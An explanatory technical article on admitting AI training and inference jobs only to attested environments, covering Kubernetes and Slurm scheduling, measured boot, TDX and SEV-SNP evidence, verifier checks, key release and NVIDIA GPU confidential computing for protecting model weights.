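# Admission control for AI workloads: attested environments, isolation levels and placement by cluster schedulers

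## What does it mean to admit an AI job only to a verified environment?

Admission control for AI workloads decides whether a job may run, and on which machines, before the job touches any sensitive data. AI developers train and serve models on clusters of machines that they often rent and share with many other users. An ordinary cluster places a job wherever it finds enough free processors and memory. Admission based on attestation also requires the machine to first prove what software it started and how that software separates one job from another. Attestation is a signed report of measurements that a remote party can check. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, recorded before that software runs.

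The idea is older than the current demand for AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a prototype that works in stages. Each server first attests to its own state, the cluster software then launches workloads only on servers that passed, and a later stage releases a workload's decryption keys only to those servers. The prototype was designed for ordinary business software, and one common aim was to keep data on servers in a particular country. The stakes are higher for AI because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are files, and anyone who copies them in readable form can run the model elsewhere.

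### Clusters, nodes and pods

Most of the vocabulary comes from Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across many machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a control plane plus a set of worker machines called nodes. A node can be a physical or virtual machine. Applications run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and normally share their node's operating system kernel. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers placed together on one node.

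According to the Kubernetes documentation, the control plane includes an API server that receives requests, a database called etcd that stores the cluster's state, and a scheduler that assigns each unassigned pod to a node. On every node, an agent called the kubelet makes sure that the assigned pods are running, and a container runtime starts the containers.

Slurm does the same work for scientific and AI clusters but uses different terms. According to SchedMD's *Overview*, a central controller manages the queue, and a small program on each node waits for work, runs it and returns the status. A Slurm job is an allocation of nodes to a user for a set time.

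### Serving, training and a running example

An inference service answers requests with a trained model. It has no planned end, and its operator adds or removes copies as demand changes. One copy may need a single GPU or several machines. A training job ends, but it needs all its machines at the same time, and the largest jobs need very many. Admission control therefore has to verify the environment each time a copy of a service restarts or moves to another node. For a training job, it has to verify every machine at once, and the result has to hold for as long as the job runs.

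Inference and training jobs also hold different secrets. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters from the vendor Confidential.ai, sorts secrets into inputs and outputs, artifacts such as model weights, and the working state a computation leaves in memory. An inference service holds the weights, its users' prompts and answers, and cached fragments of their conversations. A training job holds the weights and the training data. It also saves new versions of the weights as it runs, and each needs the same protection as the original.

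For example, a company might serve its own model on two rented machines with eight GPUs each. It stores the weights encrypted and wants them decrypted only inside an environment it has approved. Each machine usually serves the model independently, but when the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data), one job uses all sixteen GPUs and the network between the machines.

The hardware limits the company's choices. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields memory from the host's software and can attest to what it loaded, and a confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside one. NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers requires every GPU on a machine to be in confidential mode, and all the GPUs that a job uses to be in one confidential VM. The company therefore cannot give four of a machine's GPUs to a protected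 service and the other four to an ordinary experiment. When it fine-tunes a model, two confidential VMs have to exchange secrets, and each must be able to verify the other.

Someone must also hold the keys, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns this role to a key-release authority, who by default has no administrative rights over the cluster or its nodes. It separates this role from the model provider and the platform operator, who runs the cluster. In the example, the company is the model provider and the rental firm is the platform operator. The company should keep the key-release role for itself and run that service outside the rental firm's control.

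### Integrity, isolation and confidentiality

"Verified" can refer to three properties, and a machine can have any of them without the others.

Integrity means that the software and data are what their owner approved. Isolation means that one job cannot read or disturb another job's memory, devices or traffic. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the job can read its data, which is hardest to ensure during computation, when ordinary memory holds the data unencrypted.

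In what Bartock and colleagues call trusted boot, a server measures aspects of its hardware and firmware at startup and compares them with known good values. A server whose values all match has integrity at startup. But if it then runs two customers' containers on one kernel with unencrypted memory, its administrator can still read both customers' data, and a kernel bug could let one customer read the other's.

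An ordinary virtual machine has isolation without confidentiality. It keeps neighbouring customers apart, but, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out, the cloud provider can read its memory without restriction. (ANSSI is the French cybersecurity agency.)

When several pods share one confidential VM, the provider cannot read the VM's memory, but only the Linux kernel separates the pods inside it. Asad and colleagues offer this arrangement as an option, but say that a kernel exploit or a misconfigured security setting would let one pod reach another's memory, just as on a standard node. If different customers need hardware separation, each needs its own confidential nodes.

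Encrypted memory does not guarantee integrity. As ANSSI notes, a malicious administrator can alter a workload before it starts, and the hardware will then encrypt the altered program's memory just as it would the original's. Only comparing the measurements with expected values reveals the change.

### Four points at which a job can be stopped

A job passes through several stages between submission and useful work. Different people control each stage, and refusing the job has a different effect at each one.

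| Decision point | Who decides | What a refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The API server, under rules the cluster administrator sets | The cluster does not store the job, and the user gets an error |
| Node choice | The scheduler, from the pod's requirements and the recorded properties of nodes | The pod waits until a suitable node appears |
| Node start | The kubelet and other software on the chosen node | The job does not start on that node |
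| Key release | A key broker, under a policy the owner of the secret should control | The job may run, but its weights stay encrypted |

When a user submits a job, the Kubernetes API server authenticates the user and checks their permissions. It then runs admission checks before writing anything to etcd. The Kubernetes documentation describes two rounds, one for checks that may alter the request and one for checks that only accept or reject it. A single rejection ends the request. The scheduler has normally not yet picked a node for a new pod, so these checks can cover the contents of the request, such as the container image or a demand for privileged access, but they cannot verify the machine that will run the job.

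Admission control also applies only to requests that go through the API server. A kubelet can load "static" pods from a directory on its own node, and the Kubernetes documentation on bypass risks warns that a static pod that fails admission still runs, though it isn't registered with the API server. Someone with direct access to etcd can also create workloads without any admission check.

**Node choice.** The scheduler filters out nodes that do not meet the pod's requirements, scores the rest and binds the pod to the highest-scoring one. Our company could label its approved nodes and have every pod require that label, but the label is only an entry in the cluster's records, and the scheduler does not inspect the machine behind it. Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* warns that a compromised node could label itself so that pods are scheduled onto it, and recommends a reserved class of labels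 that the kubelet cannot modify. The page also says that under the standard node rules a pod keeps running if its node's labels change later. A user can also skip the selection by naming a node in the request, which the Kubernetes scheduler documentation describes as unusual but allowed.

A pod can still fail at the node after the scheduler has placed it. *How To Resolve UnexpectedAdmissionError on CMK GPU Nodes*, a support page from the GPU cloud provider Crusoe, describes nodes that reject GPU pods before allocating any GPU. Those pods never retry. Crusoe's case is a bookkeeping fault, but a node can also use this stage for security checks. In the node-level version of C8s, a plugin intercepts every container launch, compares the image's hash with a signed list, and lets only listed images start, whatever the control plane requests.

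Such a check is reliable only if the software around it is secure. Anyone who gains access to the container runtime's socket, the local channel through which the kubelet sends it instructions, can bypass the check by launching containers directly. Asad and colleagues therefore put the plugin inside a confidential VM, so that the VM's attestation covers the software that enforces the list.

A key broker releases a decryption key only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, an open-source implementation with three parts. One receives key requests, another verifies the machine's evidence (its signed report about itself), and a third stores reference values, which are the measurements expected from approved software. By default, Trustee denies any request without valid evidence.

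This is the strongest of the four for protecting data, because it does not depend on trusting the control plane. If an administrator used a static pod to start the company's container on an unapproved machine, the container would run but have access only to ciphertext. However, this does not stop a job that needs no secret. An intruder could use their own files to train a different model on the rented GPUs without requesting anything from the broker. The earlier checks are still needed to keep unapproved work off the machines.

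Slurm has counterparts to the first three. SchedMD lists plugins that apply site rules at submission, plugins that select nodes, and a digital signature that validates that a job step may execute on specific nodes. A key broker is separate from the two schedulers and can serve both.

### Who might attack, and which check answers

ANSSI advises users to define their attacker before choosing an architecture. This is sound advice because a check that stops one attacker can be irrelevant to another.

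The mildest case is another tenant, a customer whose job runs on the same machine. ANSSI judges that traditional isolation such as virtual machines should be adequate here, and recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer that makes escapes and side-channel leaks harder to exploit. The company needs to control placement and its isolation profile, the named set of rules on what separates a job from its host, its neighbours and the network.

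A hostile cluster administrator can remove the admission rules. These policies are objects in the cluster, and Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged that a sufficiently privileged user can delete them without any admission check preventing it. Version 1.36 introduced an early-stage ("alpha") feature that loads policies from files on disk, so they cannot be deleted through the API. This helps against an administrator who is careless or has only API access, but anyone who can edit the files can still change the policy. To protect against a determined administrator, the company needs a key broker that this person does not run. It also needs to restrict access to the running job, since an administrator could otherwise open a shell inside the container after the key has arrived. NVIDIA's architecture places an agent inside the confidential VM to block such commands.

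The cloud operator controls the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Only a confidential VM with attestation protects a workload from an operator who tries to read or tamper with it. The operator can still delete the pod, block its network or decline to schedule it, as NVIDIA states.

Sources disagree about how far the protection extends beyond that. NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host" on its architecture page, but "absolute" is too strong, because the architecture's own documentation puts most physical attacks out of scope. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. The disagreement is largely about physical access. Asad and colleagues trust the cloud company to keep the hardware but not to run the hypervisor, though they concede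 that the same company usually does both. That distinction makes sense if the threat is a rogue engineer or a stolen password, but much less if it is the company itself.

Someone with physical access can probe the memory bus, swap memory modules or use debug ports. Asad and colleagues cite three published attacks from 2024 and 2025, BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail, as proof that current designs are vulnerable. A scheduler rule cannot stop someone from probing the circuit board. ANSSI's answer is to use a provider the user can trust, or the user's own hardware under physical guard. Even then, the user relies on the chip's manufacturer, because every attestation report depends on the manufacturer's signing keys.

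The workload itself differs from the other cases because the outside world needs protection from the job. NVIDIA says its design does not prevent a malicious image, a flaw in the inference code, or an application that writes users' prompts to a log. Attestation would correctly confirm that the approved image had started, even though that image was the problem. The useful safeguards are reviewing the software before approving its measurement and limiting what the job can reach once it runs. Confidentiality can make these problems harder to detect, because the protection that keeps an administrator's debugging tools from reading the company's model also keeps them from observing what the model's software is doing.

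## How does a machine prove what software it started?

A tampered operating system could report the name and version of the original, so a key broker cannot rely on that report to establish what a machine is running. The evidence has to come from something that ran before the operating system and that the operating system cannot change. Measured boot is the usual way to produce this evidence.

### Measured boot

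In measured boot, each startup stage hashes, or "measures", the next stage before running it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device with three layers. A program in read-only memory runs first, measures the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader does the same with the operating system's kernel, which could in turn measure an application.

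The order matters because an attacker who replaces the bootloader can make the replacement report a false hash for the kernel, but the read-only program has already recorded the replacement's own hash before it runs. To prevent the replacement from changing that record, the machine needs to keep measurements in a place that later software can add to but cannot rewrite.

On an ordinary server, that place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the boot registers. It can only "extend" a register, and the chip then computes:

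new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the second value directly follows the first. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describes this operation as the only way to modify a register.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Suppose H is the remainder after division by 97, the register starts at 00, and the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements 41, 17 and 58. An attacker then changes the bootloader, so its measurement becomes 18.

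| Component measured | Register in the approved chain | Register with the changed bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0041 leaves 41 | 0041 leaves 41 |
| Bootloader | 4117 leaves 43 | 4118 leaves 44 |
| Kernel | 4358 leaves 90 | 4458 leaves 93 |

The kernel is the same in both chains, but the final values differ because each value in a chain depends on the one before it. A verifier that expects 90 will reject 93. The toy version is easy to cheat because a kernel with the measurement 55 would bring the altered chain back to 90. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value with SHA-256.

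Measured boot records the software a machine starts, but it does not stop an altered bootloader from running. A separate verifier has to check the record and reject the machine.

A real chain is much longer. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows the log of one Ubuntu machine that extended 136 events into its registers. A verifier could tell from the final values alone that something had changed, but not what, so the firmware also records each measurement in an event log. The verifier reapplies the formula to the logged measurements. If the results match the registers, it can rely on the log and examine each entry.

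TianoCore excludes from the registers values that change from boot to boot, such as the clock or fan speed, and values that identify one machine, such as a serial number. If firmware measured these, two healthy servers with the same software would produce different results, and no single expected value could match both.

### Three kinds of evidence

A TPM provides evidence about a whole physical server. Confidential VMs provide their own evidence, and the two main kinds, from Intel and AMD, differ in how much of the startup sequence they record.

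| | TPM on an ordinary server | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The server's firmware, bootloader and operating system | One confidential VM and the Intel software beneath it | One confidential VM and the version of the AMD firmware beneath it |
| Measurement registers | Typically 24, most of them extendable | One fixed at creation, four extendable | One fixed at launch |
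| Main omission | Protection of memory from the administrator | The host's operating system and hypervisor | The host's operating system and hypervisor, and whatever the VM loads after launch |

The TPM signs its register values with a key it holds. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the chip relies on other components to supply the measurements, so its evidence is only as reliable as the first code that runs. A TPM also doesn't encrypt memory, so the server's administrator could still read the model's weights.

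With TDX, the host is untrusted, so the signed evidence, which Intel calls a quote, does not cover the host's operating system. When a VM requests a quote, Intel's TDX Module, the software that shields protected VMs from the hypervisor, collects the VM's measurements. The processor adds a measurement of the module and authenticates the result with a hardware key. The quoting enclave, a separate Intel program on the same machine, then checks the result and signs it so that a remote party can verify it.

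The quote's first measurement, MRTD, is a hash of the VM's initial contents. The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, use the same formula as a TPM's registers, with SHA-384 as the hash. By convention, the VM's virtual firmware fills the first two, and the operating system and the software above it fill the others. That later software does not have to measure everything it loads, so a verifier has to know what the approved operating system records.

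A short hash can cover a whole disk. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a Linux feature called dm-verity, which builds a tree of hashes over every block of the system disk. They place the root hash inside the kernel image, which the startup sequence measures into RTMR1. Changing one block on the disk would change the root hash and therefore the value in RTMR1.

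The quote also contains report_data, a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with any data. The signature covers this field too. Intel suggests using it for a random number from the verifier, a public key or the hash of larger data. Yang and colleagues use it to identify individual pods when several share one confidential VM. They rejected the runtime registers for this purpose because a register only accepts additions. It would keep changing as pods came and went, and a verifier would need the history of every pod the node had ever admitted.

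AMD's report has the same 64-byte field but only one measurement of the VM. While the host loads the VM's first memory pages, the processor's security firmware updates a running hash, the launch digest (LD), with each page and its metadata. AMD's rule, slightly simplified, is LD := Hash(LD || Page || Metadata). The digest is final once the launch is complete.

The measurement doesn't cover anything the VM loads afterwards unless measured software checks it. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, a KVM Forum talk about an earlier generation of AMD's technology, describes how a hostile host could exploit this gap. The hardware measures the VM's firmware and the owner approves the measurement, but the firmware then loads a malicious kernel that the host supplied separately. The solution was to put hashes of the approved kernel, its startup files and its command line into the VM's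 initial memory, so that the hardware measures them too. The firmware then checks the kernel against these hashes before starting it.

The firmware's saved settings can cause a similar problem. QEMU is a widely used program for running virtual machines. Its documentation, *AMD Memory Encryption*, warns that the measurement does not include the area where firmware stores its settings, and tells users to build firmware that saves none.

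Cloud providers differ in how much of this evidence they give customers. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of attestation: the processor, the platform firmware, the VM's kernel and the remaining software. They find that basic deployments mainly attest the first two, and only their state at launch. A virtual TPM inside the VM can extend the record to the kernel and some applications, but customers cannot always use one. According to Google Cloud's *Access vTPMs and attestation information in Confidential GKE Nodes*, pods can access virtual TPMs only on nodes with plain AMD SEV. On SEV-SNP and TDX nodes, pods can only request access to the processor's own attestation device. Before choosing a provider, our company should find out which levels it can verify for itself. It also needs separate evidence from the GPUs, since none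 of these three sources covers them.

### Who produces, checks and uses the evidence

RFC 9334 gives the participants standard names. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence by comparing it with reference values and a policy, then issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly. An endorser is necessary because nothing measures the first layer of the machine.

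In the running example, the attester is the confidential VM on each rented machine, the relying party is the company's key broker, and the endorser is Intel or AMD. For TDX, Intel issues each registered platform a certificate, which lets a verifier trace a quote back to a genuine processor. The company can run the verifier itself or use someone else's.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to connect these roles. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result, much as an employer calls an applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result and presents it to one or more relying parties, as a traveller presents a passport at a border.

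A passport saves work because a node that needs keys from five services can go through one appraisal and show the result to each of them, even if the verifier is briefly unavailable. Intel's *Attestation tokens* describes signed results that could serve as passports, each containing the TDX measurements and the status of the platform's firmware. But a token can be out of date, because the machine, the policy or the list of known flaws may have changed since the verifier signed it. The background check is the better default for releasing model weights, because the broker makes that decision rarely, a mistake is irreversible, and a fresh appraisal takes little time compared with loading a large model. A passport suits frequent decisions with lower stakes, such as whether a node may join a pool.

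### What the verifier checks

A verifier has five main checks to make, and an attacker can exploit the absence of any one of them.

1. The verifier follows the certificates from the key that signed the evidence up to the manufacturer's root certificate, and makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. Without this check, an attacker could create a key on a laptop and sign a report with any measurements they liked. If the verifier ignored only the revocation list, a stolen key would keep working after the manufacturer had withdrawn it.

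2. It checks the signature on the evidence. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine report, with its genuine certificates, and overwrite the measurements.

3. It looks for its own nonce, an unpredictable number that it sent with the request and that the signed report has to contain. Without a nonce, an attacker could save a report from a healthy machine, alter the machine and send the old report.

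4. It compares the measurements and security settings with the values it expects. If it omitted this step, any VM on genuine hardware would pass, including one that the cloud operator had built to copy the weights. The settings matter as much as the hashes: in TDX's debug mode, the host can read the VM's private memory, so Intel advises against giving production secrets to a VM with any debug flag set.

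5. It requires a minimum version of the processor's firmware and of the other components that enforce the protection. Without that minimum, a machine with a publicly known flaw would pass, because the flaw lies beneath the VM and leaves the VM's own measurements unchanged.

Users of Intel's tools can easily miss two of these. Intel's verification library checks the certificates, the signature and the platform's version, but Intel makes the caller responsible for checking the quote's body, which contains the nonce, the measurements and the debug flags. A successful call to the library therefore proves only that some VM is running with TDX protection on a platform of a known version. A developer who treated that as approval would release the company's keys to anyone able to rent a TDX machine.

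Even with a nonce, a compromised machine could pass the verifier's request to a healthy machine, return the healthy machine's answer and collect the key for itself. Binding the report to the connection that will carry the key prevents this. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how the company's Contrast product does so. The 64-byte field holds a hash of both the nonce and the public key that the VM uses for encrypted connections. The broker can then encrypt the weights' key so that only the VM in the report can read it.

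AMD's design also keeps the host from filling in this field. The VM requests its report over an encrypted channel to the security firmware, and the hypervisor can neither read the messages nor alter them undetected. The host can also request a report about the VM, but AMD specifies that the firmware then fills the field with zeros. A verifier that requires its nonce will reject that report.

A correct nonce proves only that the machine signed the report after receiving the request. Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements in the report may be much older. A server that started in March and answers a request in June signs the measurements it took in March, and the report may omit changes made since boot.

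Choosing the minimum version requires a judgement about risk. When Intel announces a security update, machines without it begin to return an "out of date" status. A strict verifier would reject them all at once, which could take a large part of a rented cluster out of service. Intel's library gives a verifier enough data to allow a grace period, or to accept any platform that already has the fix for a particular flaw. A grace period is reasonable for a flaw that is hard to exploit, but during that time the company knowingly gives its weights to machines with a published weakness.

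On AMD machines, the hypervisor sets the "reported" firmware version in the report. The firmware never lets this exceed the installed version, so a hostile host can understate the version but not overstate it. AMD also derives the report's signing key from the reported version, which limits what an attacker can forge with a key from old firmware. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the host can also commit the installed firmware, which prevents a return to an earlier version.

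### Reference values and updates

To check a measurement, the verifier needs a reference value to compare it with. Reference values come from whoever produced the measured component, so checking one machine may require values from several suppliers. For a TDX quote, Intel refers users to the virtual firmware's maker for RTMR0 and RTMR1, the operating system's vendor for RTMR2 and the workload's owner for RTMR3.

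For physical machines, a manufacturer can publish a signed list of expected measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification Version 1.1 Revision 11* (2024) defines the file format of this list for PCs. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes a verifier that compares the event log and registers with such a list.

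The owner of a confidential VM can often calculate the expected measurement before the VM first starts. The open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* computes the SEV-SNP launch digest from the firmware, the kernel, its startup files, its command line, and the number and type of virtual processors. Changing the number or type of processors therefore changes the measurement even when the software is identical, and a verifier configured with only the original value will reject the VM. Copying the measurement from a running machine is quicker, but if someone had tampered with that machine, a verifier using the copied value would accept the tampered software.

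A matching hash proves that the machine started a particular file, but it does not show what the file does. The company could read the published source code of the VM's system image and still have no proof that the image was built from it. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so the company can review the code, build the image and calculate the measurement without relying on the supplier. Yang and colleagues build their system image this way to make its measurements predictable.

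Customers can check for themselves that firmware is safe only if its source is available. Thijsman and colleagues argue that a customer who does not want to trust the cloud provider blindly has to check every link from the processor to the application. That requires open, well-specified formats and preferably open-source firmware. If a provider keeps its virtual firmware secret, the customer can confirm that the firmware has not changed, but has to trust the provider that it was safe to begin with.

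A check strict enough to catch tampering also rejects legitimate updates, because the measurement cannot distinguish between them. Suppose the rental firm and the company agree to install a security fix in the VM's kernel. The fix changes the kernel's hash, which changes the final measurement, so after the restart the key broker refuses the machine even though it is safer than before.

The company has to add the new reference value before the first machine restarts, accept both values while the update spreads, and then delete the old one. If it forgets to delete the old value, an attacker who controls the host can start the old image, with the flaw that the update was meant to fix, and still receive the keys. Fine-tuning leaves less room for delay, because the job needs both machines and one missing reference value stops the whole job.

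A verifier that approves a signer instead of a single hash does not need a new entry for each release. With SEV-SNP, the VM's owner can sign an identity block that contains the expected measurement. The processor's firmware compares this measurement with the actual launch digest, and the report then includes a hash of the owner's public key, so the verifier can recognise the signer. Because every image the owner ever signed would pass, the verifier also has to set a minimum for the image's version number, which the report includes.

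### Who has to trust the verifier

The relying party usually doesn't examine the evidence. It acts on a result signed by the verifier, so anyone who controls the verifier can approve any machine. If the rental firm ran the verifier for our company, it would be vouching for its own equipment, and the proof would add little to the firm's written promise.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to attest first, then appraise the verifier's evidence itself. This guards against malware on an outside verifier, but the relying party then needs its own working verifier for at least one kind of machine. The choice of verifier also matters to the attester, because evidence can reveal which firmware a machine runs, and an attacker who learns that the version is weak can choose a matching exploit.

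If the company runs its own verifier, it gains control but has to secure a program that is hard to secure. Every platform has its own evidence format, so the verifier needs a module to read each one, and an attacker may have written the evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 such modules in Trustee, the key broker from NVIDIA's architecture. The modules run inside the verifier's process and depend on large libraries, including OpenSSL, where errors in reading certificates have let attackers run code remotely. A bug in the module for one rarely used processor could therefore corrupt the results for all the others.

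TrustMee moves the platform-specific code out of the verifier. The attester sends its evidence with a small program that can check it, or with a reference to that program. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a WebAssembly sandbox, which limits what the program can access. The verifier then includes the program's hash and its signer's public key in the result.

If a machine supplies the program used to evaluate it, a dishonest machine could send one that approves everything. The verifier therefore treats the program as one more measurement and checks it against the company's policy, which lists the programs or signers accepted for each platform. The verifier picks the policy without relying on anything the program reports. A program that approves everything would still run, but this check would fail because its hash would not be on the list.

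TrustMee's sandbox adds delays that would not be noticeable next to the time it takes to load a large model. In tests with 50 runs per setting, Sadri Sinaki and colleagues found that TrustMee took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's native code to check SEV-SNP evidence. When the verifier performed the cryptography outside the sandbox, the ratio fell to 1.47, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. TDX checks took 3.17 times as long as native code using the same library, though they were 3.3% faster than Trustee's, which used a slower library. Compiling a program on first use adds about a quarter to half a second.

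TrustMee limits the damage a faulty checker can do, but an approved checker with a logic error can still accept bad evidence for its own platform, and the sandbox will not prevent this. The sandbox is also open to attack, since its compiler has had two known flaws on common processors that could have let a program escape. TrustMee leaves open how an operator should decide which signers to trust. For a TDX machine the natural candidate is Intel, which already vouches for the processor and signs the quoting enclave, so the operator would rely on Intel for both the evidence and the program that checks it.

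## How are GPUs and groups of machines included in the proof?

A confidential VM's evidence doesn't cover the GPUs, where most of the model's computation happens, or the second machine that a fine-tuning job uses. The company needs proof of both before it releases the key to its weights.

### Why the GPU needs its own proof

A GPU can only compute on unencrypted data, so the VM has to give it decrypted weights. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how NVIDIA's protection works on an H100. They explain that in the GPU's normal mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change its control registers and memory over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. So even an administrator who cannot read the VM's memory could wait for the VM to load the model and then copy the weights from the GPU.

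NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks the host from that region and from most of the registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the firewall by reading an H100's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exposed ones are harmless.

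A firewall restricts access to the H100's memory, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the memory chips hold their contents unencrypted, and NVIDIA added memory encryption in the next generation, Blackwell. The H100's main defence against physical probing is that the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

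### From startup to the ready state

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At startup, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, from a built-in secret and measurements of the firmware, and certifies that key with the identity key. Different firmware would therefore produce different measurements and a different attestation key.

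The NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the GPU next use SPDM, a standard protocol, to establish a shared secret, from which both derive a set of encryption keys. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the VM encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results return the same way. Each channel also keeps a counter, so decryption fails if the host resends an old message.

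A verifier then requests a report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks NVIDIA's online service to see whether any of them have been revoked. It also downloads signed reference values for the reported driver and firmware versions. If every measurement matches, software in the VM can switch the GPU to its READY state, in which it accepts work. In NVIDIA's *Early Access* documentation for confidential containers, an attestation agent inside the VM makes this switch.

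The READY state alone is not proof to an outside party, because a modified VM could skip the comparison and make the switch anyway. The company has to verify the VM's own measurements to know that the agent is the approved one.

### Who checks the GPU's report

The comparison can run inside the VM or on a remote service. Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing* describes a local check in which a script requests a GPU report with a random nonce as the VM boots. The script checks that confidential mode is on, the firmware signatures are valid and the certificates are still in force. If the check fails, the VM does not finish booting.

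The local verifier that Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied makes the comparison inside the VM but still contacts NVIDIA's services for revocation data and reference values. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The remote option is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA configures Trustee, the key broker software, to use it for GPU evidence by default. Intel offers a similar arrangement, where its service verifies the VM's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

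A local check suits the switch to READY because it stops a VM from using a bad GPU even when no key is involved. For key release, the company should have its broker check the GPU evidence as well, because the policy is then outside the machine being checked. Both checks still depend on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, certifies its keys and publishes the reference values. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of these tools by the security firm CENSUS, found that the core attestation steps worked as expected, but criticised firmware that outsiders cannot verify and the concentration of trust in vendors.

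### How to tie a GPU to a VM

The processor signs one report and the GPU signs another. Both can be genuine and still describe different machines, even when they are sent in one message. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers attackers who coordinate several machines of their own to mislead a verifier in this way.

One solution uses the 64-byte field that a VM can fill before the processor signs its report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose users do not trust the machines' owners. Each VM obtains a signed report on all its GPUs, embeds that report and details of the node in the field, and then requests the TDX quote. A full GPU report is far larger than 64 bytes, so in practice the field has to hold a hash, which would not match a substituted GPU report. Each VM repeats the procedure about every 72 minutes.

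The hash proves that software in the VM had this GPU report when it requested the quote, but not that the GPU is attached to the VM. The verifier relies on the approved driver and agent for that, because they request the report from the GPU they use and send work only to that GPU. The VM's measurements have to cover both programs, because altered software could put the hash of any GPU report in the quote, and the quote's signature would still be valid.

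Cloud providers and chipmakers do not yet share a format for the combined attestation result. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes one to the IETF for TDX VMs with one or more NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A verifier combines the evidence into a single result, which a key broker would require before releasing anything. The profile is intended to show that the components form one trust domain, so that nobody can substitute one of them.

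*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds the application to the attestation chain to protect secrets from a Kubernetes administrator who opens a shell inside the confidential VM. When EnclaveX starts, the VM sends its own evidence and the GPU's to a configuration service, which runs in a TEE and returns a signing key. A module in the VM's kernel then hashes the running AI application and signs the hash. The service compares the hash with the owner's policy and gives the decryption keys to that application only.

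An administrator with a shell would not receive the keys, and EnclaveX turns off the kernel features that could dump the application's memory. However, in the performance tests the application had no memory encryption beyond the VM's own, so it relied on the VM's kernel to separate it from the administrator's shell. A serious kernel flaw could break that separation.

### Several GPUs, and parts of one

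A large model needs several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. They use NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which passes through switches on larger machines. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential VM, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. This mode encrypts traffic between the VM and each GPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so someone who could tap those connections could read or alter what the GPUs exchange.

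Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, though software support came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590.

More GPUs also produce more evidence, and NVIDIA warns that the signed result for a VM with many devices can exceed the size limit for HTTP headers. The request then fails even if every device is healthy. Switching off Trustee's verbose results avoids this.

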